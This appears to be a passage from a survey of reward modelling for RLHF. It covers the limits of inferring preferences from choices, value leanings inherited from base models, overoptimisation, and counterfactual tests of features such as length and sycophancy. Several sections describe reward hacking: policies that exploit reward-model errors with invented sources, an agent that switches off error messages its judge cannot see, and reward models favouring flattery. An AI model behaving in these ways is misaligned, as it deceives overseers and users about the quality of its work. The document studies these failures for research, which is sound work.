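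Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded. A judge might prefer a chatbot's confident guess because it turned out to be right, or an answer that admitted the evidence was weak. If developers assume the wrong way of judging, they can draw the wrong conclusion from a sincere label. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise the best action, which is less likely when they know little about the subject.

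### Wanting something and choosing well

To infer people's preferences from their choices, we have to assume something about how well they pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can never tell from choices alone whether that assumption is right. For example, if a man always chooses cake over fruit, at least three explanations fit his choices.

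| Value to him of cake and fruit | How he chooses | What he picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | He picks what he wants most | Cake |
| 0 and 1 | He picks what he wants least | Cake |
| 0 and 0 | He picks cake whatever he wants | Cake |

The second explanation is an extreme version of a familiar one, that he would rather eat fruit for his health but keeps giving in to cake. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns wants into choices a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line because a planner can ignore the reward, as in the third row.

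Watching the man in more situations doesn't help us tell which explanation is right. Suppose he switches to fruit when the cake is stale. On the first explanation he wants stale cake less than fruit, while on the second he wants it more and still picks what he wants least. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, calls such explanations "prediction-identical". Even if we start out thinking that one of them is much less likely, no later choice will make it any less likely.

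Picking the simplest explanation would not reliably tell us what the man values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Any explanation has to reproduce the man's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The third explanation comes close to that minimum, because it needs only that program and a reward of zero. The explanation that, in every situation, he wants to do exactly what he does is nearly as short.

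We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns the first row into the second and adds very little to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but they prove the rest, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short.

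People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that people choose the better option more often than not. Asking the man what he wants would help only if we also assumed that he knows and would tell us truthfully. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

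A less extreme version of the problem arises when judges don't read carefully. Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A. They may have read both responses closely and found A slightly better, by about 0.4 points. Or A may be two points better, but the judges read so inattentively that only a fifth of the difference affected their choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons can't separate how good the responses are from how attentive the judges were and what they choose by default. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind would remove the ambiguity.

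The three explanations of the man's behaviour predict the same choices in all circumstances, so asking what he would choose if things were different can't show which one is right. But they imply different things about what would be good for him. An assistant ordering his dessert should choose cake if the first explanation is right and fruit if the second is, while if the third is right, it makes no difference. A model could therefore predict people's choices very well, even in new circumstances, without knowing which of those choices are bad for them.

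Other mistakes about how people choose show up when circumstances change. Suppose a woman goes to the dentist twice a year, and we wrongly assume that she never thinks about the future. We would have to conclude that she enjoys the visits, which would fit her past choices perfectly. If a new treatment made tooth decay impossible, we would expect her to keep going, and we would probably be wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model with a wrong assumption can fit choices perfectly and still give the wrong rewards and wrong what-if predictions. It also cites work showing that the data can be enough to determine some what-if predictions without being enough to determine the reward.

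### When the ambiguity is harmless

Developers rarely need to know the exact reward. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the model has learned. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, data are good enough for a given purpose, such as finding the best policy, if rewards that would produce the same data always lead to the same result for that purpose.

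Comparisons can be enough to find the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The probability of choosing one trajectory over another determines the difference between their returns. If we know all these differences, we know every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change which policy is best.

The argument holds only if judges make unlimited comparisons of all possible trajectories and make errors in the way the model assumes. Without those errors, two reward functions can fit the same comparisons but lead to different actions, as in the gambling example.

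The environment also has to stay the same. Suppose we watch someone decide whether to take the gamble at even odds, and infer from her choices that it is worth half a point to her. Winning might be worth 11 points and losing −10, or winning might be worth 1 point and losing 0. If the chance of winning falls to 10%, the gamble is worth −7.9 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so she should refuse it in the first and take it in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from behaviour in this way can be almost anything once the odds have changed.

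Finally, judges have to see everything that matters to them. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and can switch off the error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether the messages are on or off, and the judge sees only the log. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely and the average is six points, an installation with messages on and one with messages off might be worth six points each, ten and two, or two and ten. In the last case, the agent should switch the messages off.

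This ambiguity remains even if we know exactly what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues show that her choices can't rule out any change to the returns that averages to zero over what she thinks may have happened, provided that some reward could produce it. The ambiguity is absent in another of their installation examples, where the task's structure lets the judge's choices determine every return up to a constant. But judges of chatbot answers often can't see what matters. For example, if a judge can't tell a real reference from an invented one, her choices show only how much she values a reference that might be either.

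### "Love" and "freedom"

When more than one reward function fits the preference labels, something other than the labels determines which one a reward model learns. One possible influence is the base model, the existing language model that developers start from. The reward model may keep some of what the base model learned before any training on preference labels.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in ten open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word or other piece of text, such as part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about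 128,000.

Two models that one developer trained on the same preference data gave noticeably different results. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to "freedom".

The researchers also had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that website visitors had compared in pairs. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Between a model's ranking and the human ranking, it was 0.29. The visitors put "Universe" first, while the models placed it about 320th on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the models didn't, so some of the gap may not be due to different values.

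These ten models differed in more than their base model. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank words similarly, and similar leaderboard positions explained far more of the pattern than a shared base model did. The 2025 study is therefore fairly weak evidence that the base model causes the differences.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the cause more directly. It used a dictionary that psychologists had developed to classify words by two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst.

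When scoring words for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't simply giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

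The same difference was present before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma chat models gave to each word as an answer. In all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love". Earlier versions of two of these models, not yet trained to follow instructions, showed a similar split between agency and communion.

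### How many labels it took to shrink the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on a Llama model with three billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing.

They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma models, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma models did, and they still differed from the Llama models at the largest amount of data.

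Another group's reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The group used a training method meant to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this method may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

The experiments don't quite establish that two models with the same accuracy favoured different values, which would be especially telling. Christian and colleagues describe the ten existing models as performing similarly on RewardBench, but they report leaderboard positions, which ranged from 3rd to 40th. They give no accuracy figures for the models they trained themselves. The Llama-based model that put "freedom" first was 23rd, and its Gemma-based counterpart was 40th. Still, a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain the split between agency and communion, because the other three Gemma-based models ranked above all the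 Llama-based ones.

One-word answers are also an unusual test, because few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a mistake. A model that prefers one of these words may not favour the same value when it scores a page of advice. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers that one of the models scored highly and found broadly similar patterns, but they didn't test whether the differences between base models also appeared with longer answers.

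The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more labels, so it wasn't an ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data. The datasets probably contained few comparisons relevant to love and freedom, so the models relied on what they had learned before. Developers could fix this shortage by collecting labels on answers that appeal to one value or the other, but they would first have to notice it, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would contain few comparisons that could reveal it.

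## What happens when an accurate reward model is optimised?

Training a policy against a reward model can expose errors that held-out comparisons miss, because the policy changes its responses in whatever way raises the score and may produce responses unlike any in the dataset. If the reward model has learned why people prefer what they do, its scores should still be a good guide to the new responses. But a policy can turn out badly even when the reward model ranks every response correctly, so a bad result doesn't always mean that the reward model failed to understand human values.

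### How a rare error becomes a common one

Developers usually collect preferences between responses that the language model wrote before RLHF. As training changes the language model, the reward model has to score kinds of responses that were rare in its own training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the scores usually keep rising while the quality of the responses, as judged by people, levels off or falls.

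This can happen even when accuracy is almost perfect. Suppose the initial model invents sources in one of every 10,000 responses. These responses are worth nothing, but the reward model gives them ten points. It scores all other responses correctly, at between zero and five points. Only about one held-out pair in 5,000 contains an invented source, so accuracy is at least 99.98%. Yet the policy with the highest possible score writes only responses with invented sources. If the initial model invented sources even less often, accuracy would be closer to 100%, but the highest-scoring policy would be the same. So no accuracy below 100% on the initial model's responses can guarantee a good policy.

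The harder developers optimise, the sooner the error matters. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest method, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 16 responses, the chance that at least one has an invented source is 0.16%. With 10,000, it is 63%. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, but it also takes time to find rare responses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that scoring a response wrongly makes almost no difference over a training run of a given length if that response is rare enough at the start.

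More labels would help, since 100,000 pairs would include about 20 answers with invented sources. But Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited labels may not lead to the best policy. If a reward model can't match people's judgments exactly, training finds the closest fit on the initial model's responses, which is usually not the closest fit on the responses the policy writes later. They therefore retrain the reward model during RLHF, giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write. This produced better policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels, so the original labels must have contained useful information that ordinary training had not used.

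### Robots trained on accurate rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gave an early controlled demonstration using simulated robots, for which researchers can write down the true reward. The three tasks were moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded good and bad attempts by adding random actions to an expert robot's behaviour, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. A small neural network learned a reward from about 52,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

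| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward failed, yet the learned reward scored it higher than the robot that succeeded. For feeding, the learned reward gave the failed robot 277 and the successful one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129. Too little training therefore doesn't explain the failures.

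The feeding robot's error arose because the learned reward tracked the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, when it should have tracked the absolute distance. In most recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where the two distances are equal. If the spoon ends up ten centimetres behind the mouth, the absolute distance is 10 but the signed distance is −10, which the learned reward scores as better than the 0 for reaching the mouth. Distance from the mouth does matter for feeding, so this wasn't a spurious feature in the usual sense.

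In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but scored a folded, spinning arm above both. In the recordings, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, and spinning let the robot reach speeds that the recordings didn't contain. Removing irrelevant inputs such as speed improved the results greatly. The itch-scratching robot kept failing even without irrelevant inputs and with error-free labels. Its results improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, so the network probably couldn't work out from raw measurements what counts as scratching.

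They also found that small differences in accuracy poorly predicted how well the robots performed. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse robots than others with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food, and 4% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

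*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a simpler example, in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to its goal and stops there, still water is a reliable sign of success. But a reward model that learns to score still water highly will reward an agent for standing still anywhere. The data fitted both a reward for reaching the goal and a reward for still water. With standard training, the reward the model learned varied between runs of the same experiment, so chance helped determine the result.

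These reward models were small networks that had no information about patients or food beyond what the recordings contained. Language models start with far more information, so they might make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### Overoptimisation in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in language models from OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, instead of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

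They described the curves with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's responses have moved from the initial model's. The change in the gold score was about

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come with about 150 responses to choose from, and the whole gain would be gone at about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

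Reward models withstood optimisation better when they were larger or trained on more labels. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand it equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. This is some support for judging reward models by how well they predict comparisons.

But the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose a reward model's score is the true value of a response plus an independent random error, where both are normally distributed and the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value. The model would be right on about 85% of pairs, well below the feeding robot's 97.6%. Yet if one response scored a point higher than another, its true value would be higher by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8 points, on average. Optimising this reward model would raise the true value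 by less than the score, but the true value would never start to fall.

Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues infer that not all the errors were of this harmless kind. They think the main cause was that the reward model relied on features that stop indicating quality outside the training data, though random errors with occasional extreme values could also produce a decline. Their example is length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers when a short one was preferable.

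The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what they really want. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has the same limitation but shows more clearly how much additional labels help. Its gold model had 70 billion parameters, and its smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. In the paper's theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the greatest possible gain by only about 40%.

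That limit applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, so a disappointing policy may reflect too few labels. But the theory treats the value of each response as an independent random draw. Under that assumption, knowing why one response is good would not help predict the value of another, so there would be no general reasons for a model to learn. In practice, good answers have a lot in common, and a model that had grasped the reasons for people's preferences might need far fewer labels. The formula's close fit to real reward models is therefore weak evidence that they have not grasped those reasons, though slow growth could have many causes.

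### How well accuracy forecasts the result

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. A model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can choose the best of four answers, which is much like choosing the best of 16, and the answers in best-of-n sampling still come from the initial language model.

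RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one language model against 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before training, and a comparable model trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged close to 60.3, so a better score made little difference once a reward model was reasonably good.

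Some reward models with even higher scores did much worse. They started from a different language model than the policy did, or learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues describe this as the difference between on-policy and off-policy training. Starting from a different model hurt results the most, and in that case some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. They advise applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

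Accuracy on a test that closely matches the intended use can better predict how a policy trained against the reward model will perform. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures and trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on their test explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the policies handled cultural questions, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated version of the general-purpose RewardBench.

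However, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the reward models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on the cultural content of a response. A reward model can therefore be useful for training without having learned why people prefer some responses to others. The forecast may also look more accurate than it is, because a language model rated the policies' answers on two of the three cultural benchmarks, and some of the same surface features could have influenced its ratings.

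Accuracy was the weakest predictor of improvement in the study by Shang and colleagues. They trained four language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model to measure the true improvement. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was never above 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A version of accuracy that ignored errors unlikely to affect training usually predicted improvement better, but still not well.

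### Why a sound reward model can produce a poor policy

One reason accuracy predicts the results of training so poorly is that it depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Training makes a response more likely when its score is above the policy's average, and the change is larger the further above average the score is. Suppose a policy's typical responses have true values between 0 and 4, and a reward model ranks them perfectly but gives them scores between 2.00 and 2.04. Its accuracy is 100%, but training against it will hardly change the policy.

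Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general result of this kind. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over responses that the initial policy would write. Reducing it to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. In the example above, developers could just multiply the scores by 100. But rescaling doesn't help if a reward model already spreads its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never writes, and bunches together the ones it does write.

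To test this, the researchers trained five reward models on labels from a simulated true reward. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together while keeping their order. They put all the scores on a common scale and trained a language model against each reward. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model and the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on existing dataset |
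|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the initial policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with scores moved closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with perfect accuracy but low variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even the unaltered true reward did worse than one of the trained reward models. The ranking of reward models also depended on the policy, because a reward model may give widely spread scores to one language model's typical responses but similar scores to another's.

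Accuracy still matters. After one pass through the prompts, the average of accuracy and variance had a correlation of 0.94 with the true improvement, higher than either measure alone. With longer training, the learned reward models reached their limit sooner than the true reward did, and policies trained against them could start to get worse. Razin and colleagues also note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. The same reward model could therefore seem excellent or poor depending on how developers used it.

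A reward model with errors can even produce a better policy than an accurate one. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. When they trained the policy on these true values, it got stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. When they wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy learned to write the best one without getting stuck.

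### When a failure is evidence about understanding

Slow improvement is weak evidence about whether a reward model has learned the right reasons. A policy that ends up worse than it started is stronger evidence of a problem with the reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) calls this outcome "reward hacking" when the policy was optimised for a reward that correlates with the true one. Low variance in the reward model's scores wouldn't cause this on its own, because scores that are close together but in the right order still favour better responses.

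Even so, reward hacking doesn't prove that a model has no understanding of values. Heavy optimisation searches for a reward model's worst mistakes, and the same search might find serious mistakes in human judgement too. Someone who knows exactly why people want accurate medical advice could still be fooled by the most misleading of a million answers. The feeding reward also got part of the task right, since it scored spilling the food below feeding the patient, but it was wrong about what happens beyond the mouth.

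Researchers can find out what went wrong by directly comparing the reward model's scores for good and bad behaviour, as Tien and colleagues did. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the fault is in the scores and not only in the training method. Researchers can then look for the feature responsible. In the feeding task, they could have found the error without training a robot, by comparing the scores for a spoon at the patient's mouth and one behind the patient's head.

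## Does a reward model respond when only the relevant feature is changed?

Changing one thing at a time is harder in text than in a simulator, where researchers can move a spoon from the patient's mouth to behind the patient's head and leave everything else alone. Lengthening an answer, for example, usually also adds content or changes the tone. Several research groups have still found ways to test which features a reward model relies on, by rewriting answers or by altering the model's internal workings.

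### Why comparing averages misleads

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers is the simplest way to check whether a reward model relies on length, but it can mislead when length is correlated with correctness. Suppose a model gives three points to a correct answer and none to an incorrect one, whatever its length. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are correct but only 40% of the short ones, the long answers will average 2.4 points and the short ones 1.2, even though length has no effect on the score. If the model also took 1.2 points off every long answer, the two averages would be equal, and the comparison would miss a real effect of length.

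Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, instead ask how the score would change if a response had a feature and was otherwise the same. Let Y(1) be a response to prompt X with the feature, Y(0) the same response without it, and R the reward model's score. The average treatment effect is

ATE = average of [R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

over the prompts and responses of interest. In the example above, the treatment effect of length is zero for the first model and −1.2 for the second. This is Woodward's idea of explanation by intervention, applied to a reward model.

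The averages can also depend on which responses we start from. Removing the useful part of a good answer may lower the score more than a rewrite can raise the score of a bad one, so Reber and colleagues calculate the effect separately for responses that had the feature and responses that lacked it. The dataset contains only one version of each response, so someone has to write the other.

### Why RATE rewrites each response twice

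Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the missing versions. Their method has five steps:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the feature, such as a positive tone.
2. Ask GPT-4o to reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the feature is back as it was.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
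5. Average these differences.

The comparison leaves out the original response because GPT-4o always changes more than it was asked to. For example, it nearly always corrects typos. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether beginning with a vowel affected the score, which it presumably shouldn't. One review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. But the second rewrite, which began with a vowel again and had no typos, also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero.

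As the researchers added typos to more words, the comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. Comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of the "length bias" in reward models may come from how people measured it. The result for helpfulness is less reassuring, because people do want helpful answers and the models responded to helpfulness less than the averages implied. This may only be because GPT-4o's rewrites changed helpfulness by less than it varies in ordinary data.

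Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption could easily fail. Suppose GPT-4o tends to drop a fact when it shortens an answer, but doesn't invent one when it lengthens an answer. Lengthening a short answer would keep the fact, and shortening it again would lose it. RATE would count the value of the fact as an effect of length.

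### Five features and what people think of them

RATE measures what a reward model responds to, but not whether people respond in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same pairs of answers. They chose five features common in text written by language models: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to make counterfactual pairs, in which one version of an answer had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

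The four reward models tested, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at above 50%. The models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people least on this feature because people liked the structured versions too.

Three general language models used as judges also often disagreed with people, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

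Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model tended to favour these features, while people slightly disliked them when they came without other advantages. These correlations are much better evidence than correlations in ordinary data, because the two answers in each pair differ mainly in the feature being tested.

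The models may have picked up some of these tendencies from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers was structured, the judge chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the judge chose it 54.4% of the time, which is a slight imbalance to produce such a strong preference. The study doesn't rule out that some of the preference came from the language models the developers started with.

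Model error accounts for only part of the 39.4%, since people may have been almost evenly divided on many of the sycophantic answers. Participants could also declare a tie, which the study's formula counts against a model only when the model picks the answer with more of the feature.

### Less reliance, same accuracy

Bharadwaj and colleagues next tried to remove this reliance. They took comparisons from the training data in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer the judge had rejected. They then retrained the reward models on these new pairs and some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

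Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

| Feature | What the altered version does | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones | −22.8 points |
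| Jargon | Uses technical terms where plain ones would do | −17.1 points |
| Length | Makes the same points in more words | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Flatters the user or agrees too readily | +3.8 points |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list | +4.7 points |

The problem with the length model and the factual model also occurs in real systems. Retraining barely changed the reward models' benchmark accuracy, but it changed their disagreement with people about vague answers by more than 20 points. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have had no reason to prefer one version to the other.

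Retraining moved the models further from people's preferences on two features, lists and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the original models already liked lists about as much as people did and liked sycophancy less. This is likely, because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the new training pairs, so a model can fit them by learning to mark the feature down instead of learning to ignore it or to judge when it helps. With only 100 test pairs per feature, changes of four or five points could also be chance. And since GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, some of the improvement on jargon and vagueness may come from recognising how GPT-4o adds them.

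### Training on what should matter

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to train against. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start instead with the features that ought to matter. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial comparison to a preference dataset.

To make the first kind of pair, a language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse. The version with more of that quality gets the "preferred" label. To make the second kind, the researchers put two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. For example, if the question is about tides, two answers about ibuprofen are equally unhelpful, even if one is longer and better formatted.

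If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

When two answers are labeled as a tie, the loss is smallest, at 0.69, if the model scores them equally, and rises to 1.13 if it scores either one two points higher. Training therefore discourages the model from giving points for length or formatting alone, and the researchers don't need to know beforehand which surface features it might use.

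In one comparison using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, and 87.8% with Crome. So training of this kind can raise accuracy on a standard benchmark, though the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues did not. Most of Crome's advantage over the earlier method came from the safety and reasoning questions. This may be because surface features are a poor guide to the right answer there, as when a harmful response is politely worded.

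Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original benchmark, only slightly less than the earlier method's 21.5%. Crome also relies on a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, to identify which qualities matter. If Gemini misidentifies what people value, the reward model will learn the same mistake.

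In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model. They split its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from the first part only. They train a second network to predict the judges' choices from the other part, and adjust the representation during training to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

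This raised accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics datasets from 83.0% to 85.6%, and on unfamiliar dialogue datasets from 59.7% to 62.3%. In another experiment, the researchers planted a false cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added the phrase to each answer independently, the answer with the phrase was the preferred one in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it no longer indicated which answer was preferred.

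An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2% on test data from the same source as its training data, while the new method's fell by only 1.7 points. If the ordinary model had simply followed the phrase whenever only one answer contained it, we would expect an accuracy of about 62%, slightly better than the actual result. Only one answer contained the phrase in 42% of pairs, and following it would be right in half of them.

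It isn't clear why the method works so well here. The first part of the representation is supposed to hold whatever predicts the labels, and in the altered training data the phrase did predict them. Nothing in the training identifies the phrase as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues limit how much information the first part can hold, which may exclude some cues, but not necessarily the ones people don't care about. Their evidence on length is weaker because they compared average scores for answers of different lengths, a comparison that has the problem RATE was designed to avoid.

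### Testing proposed explanations

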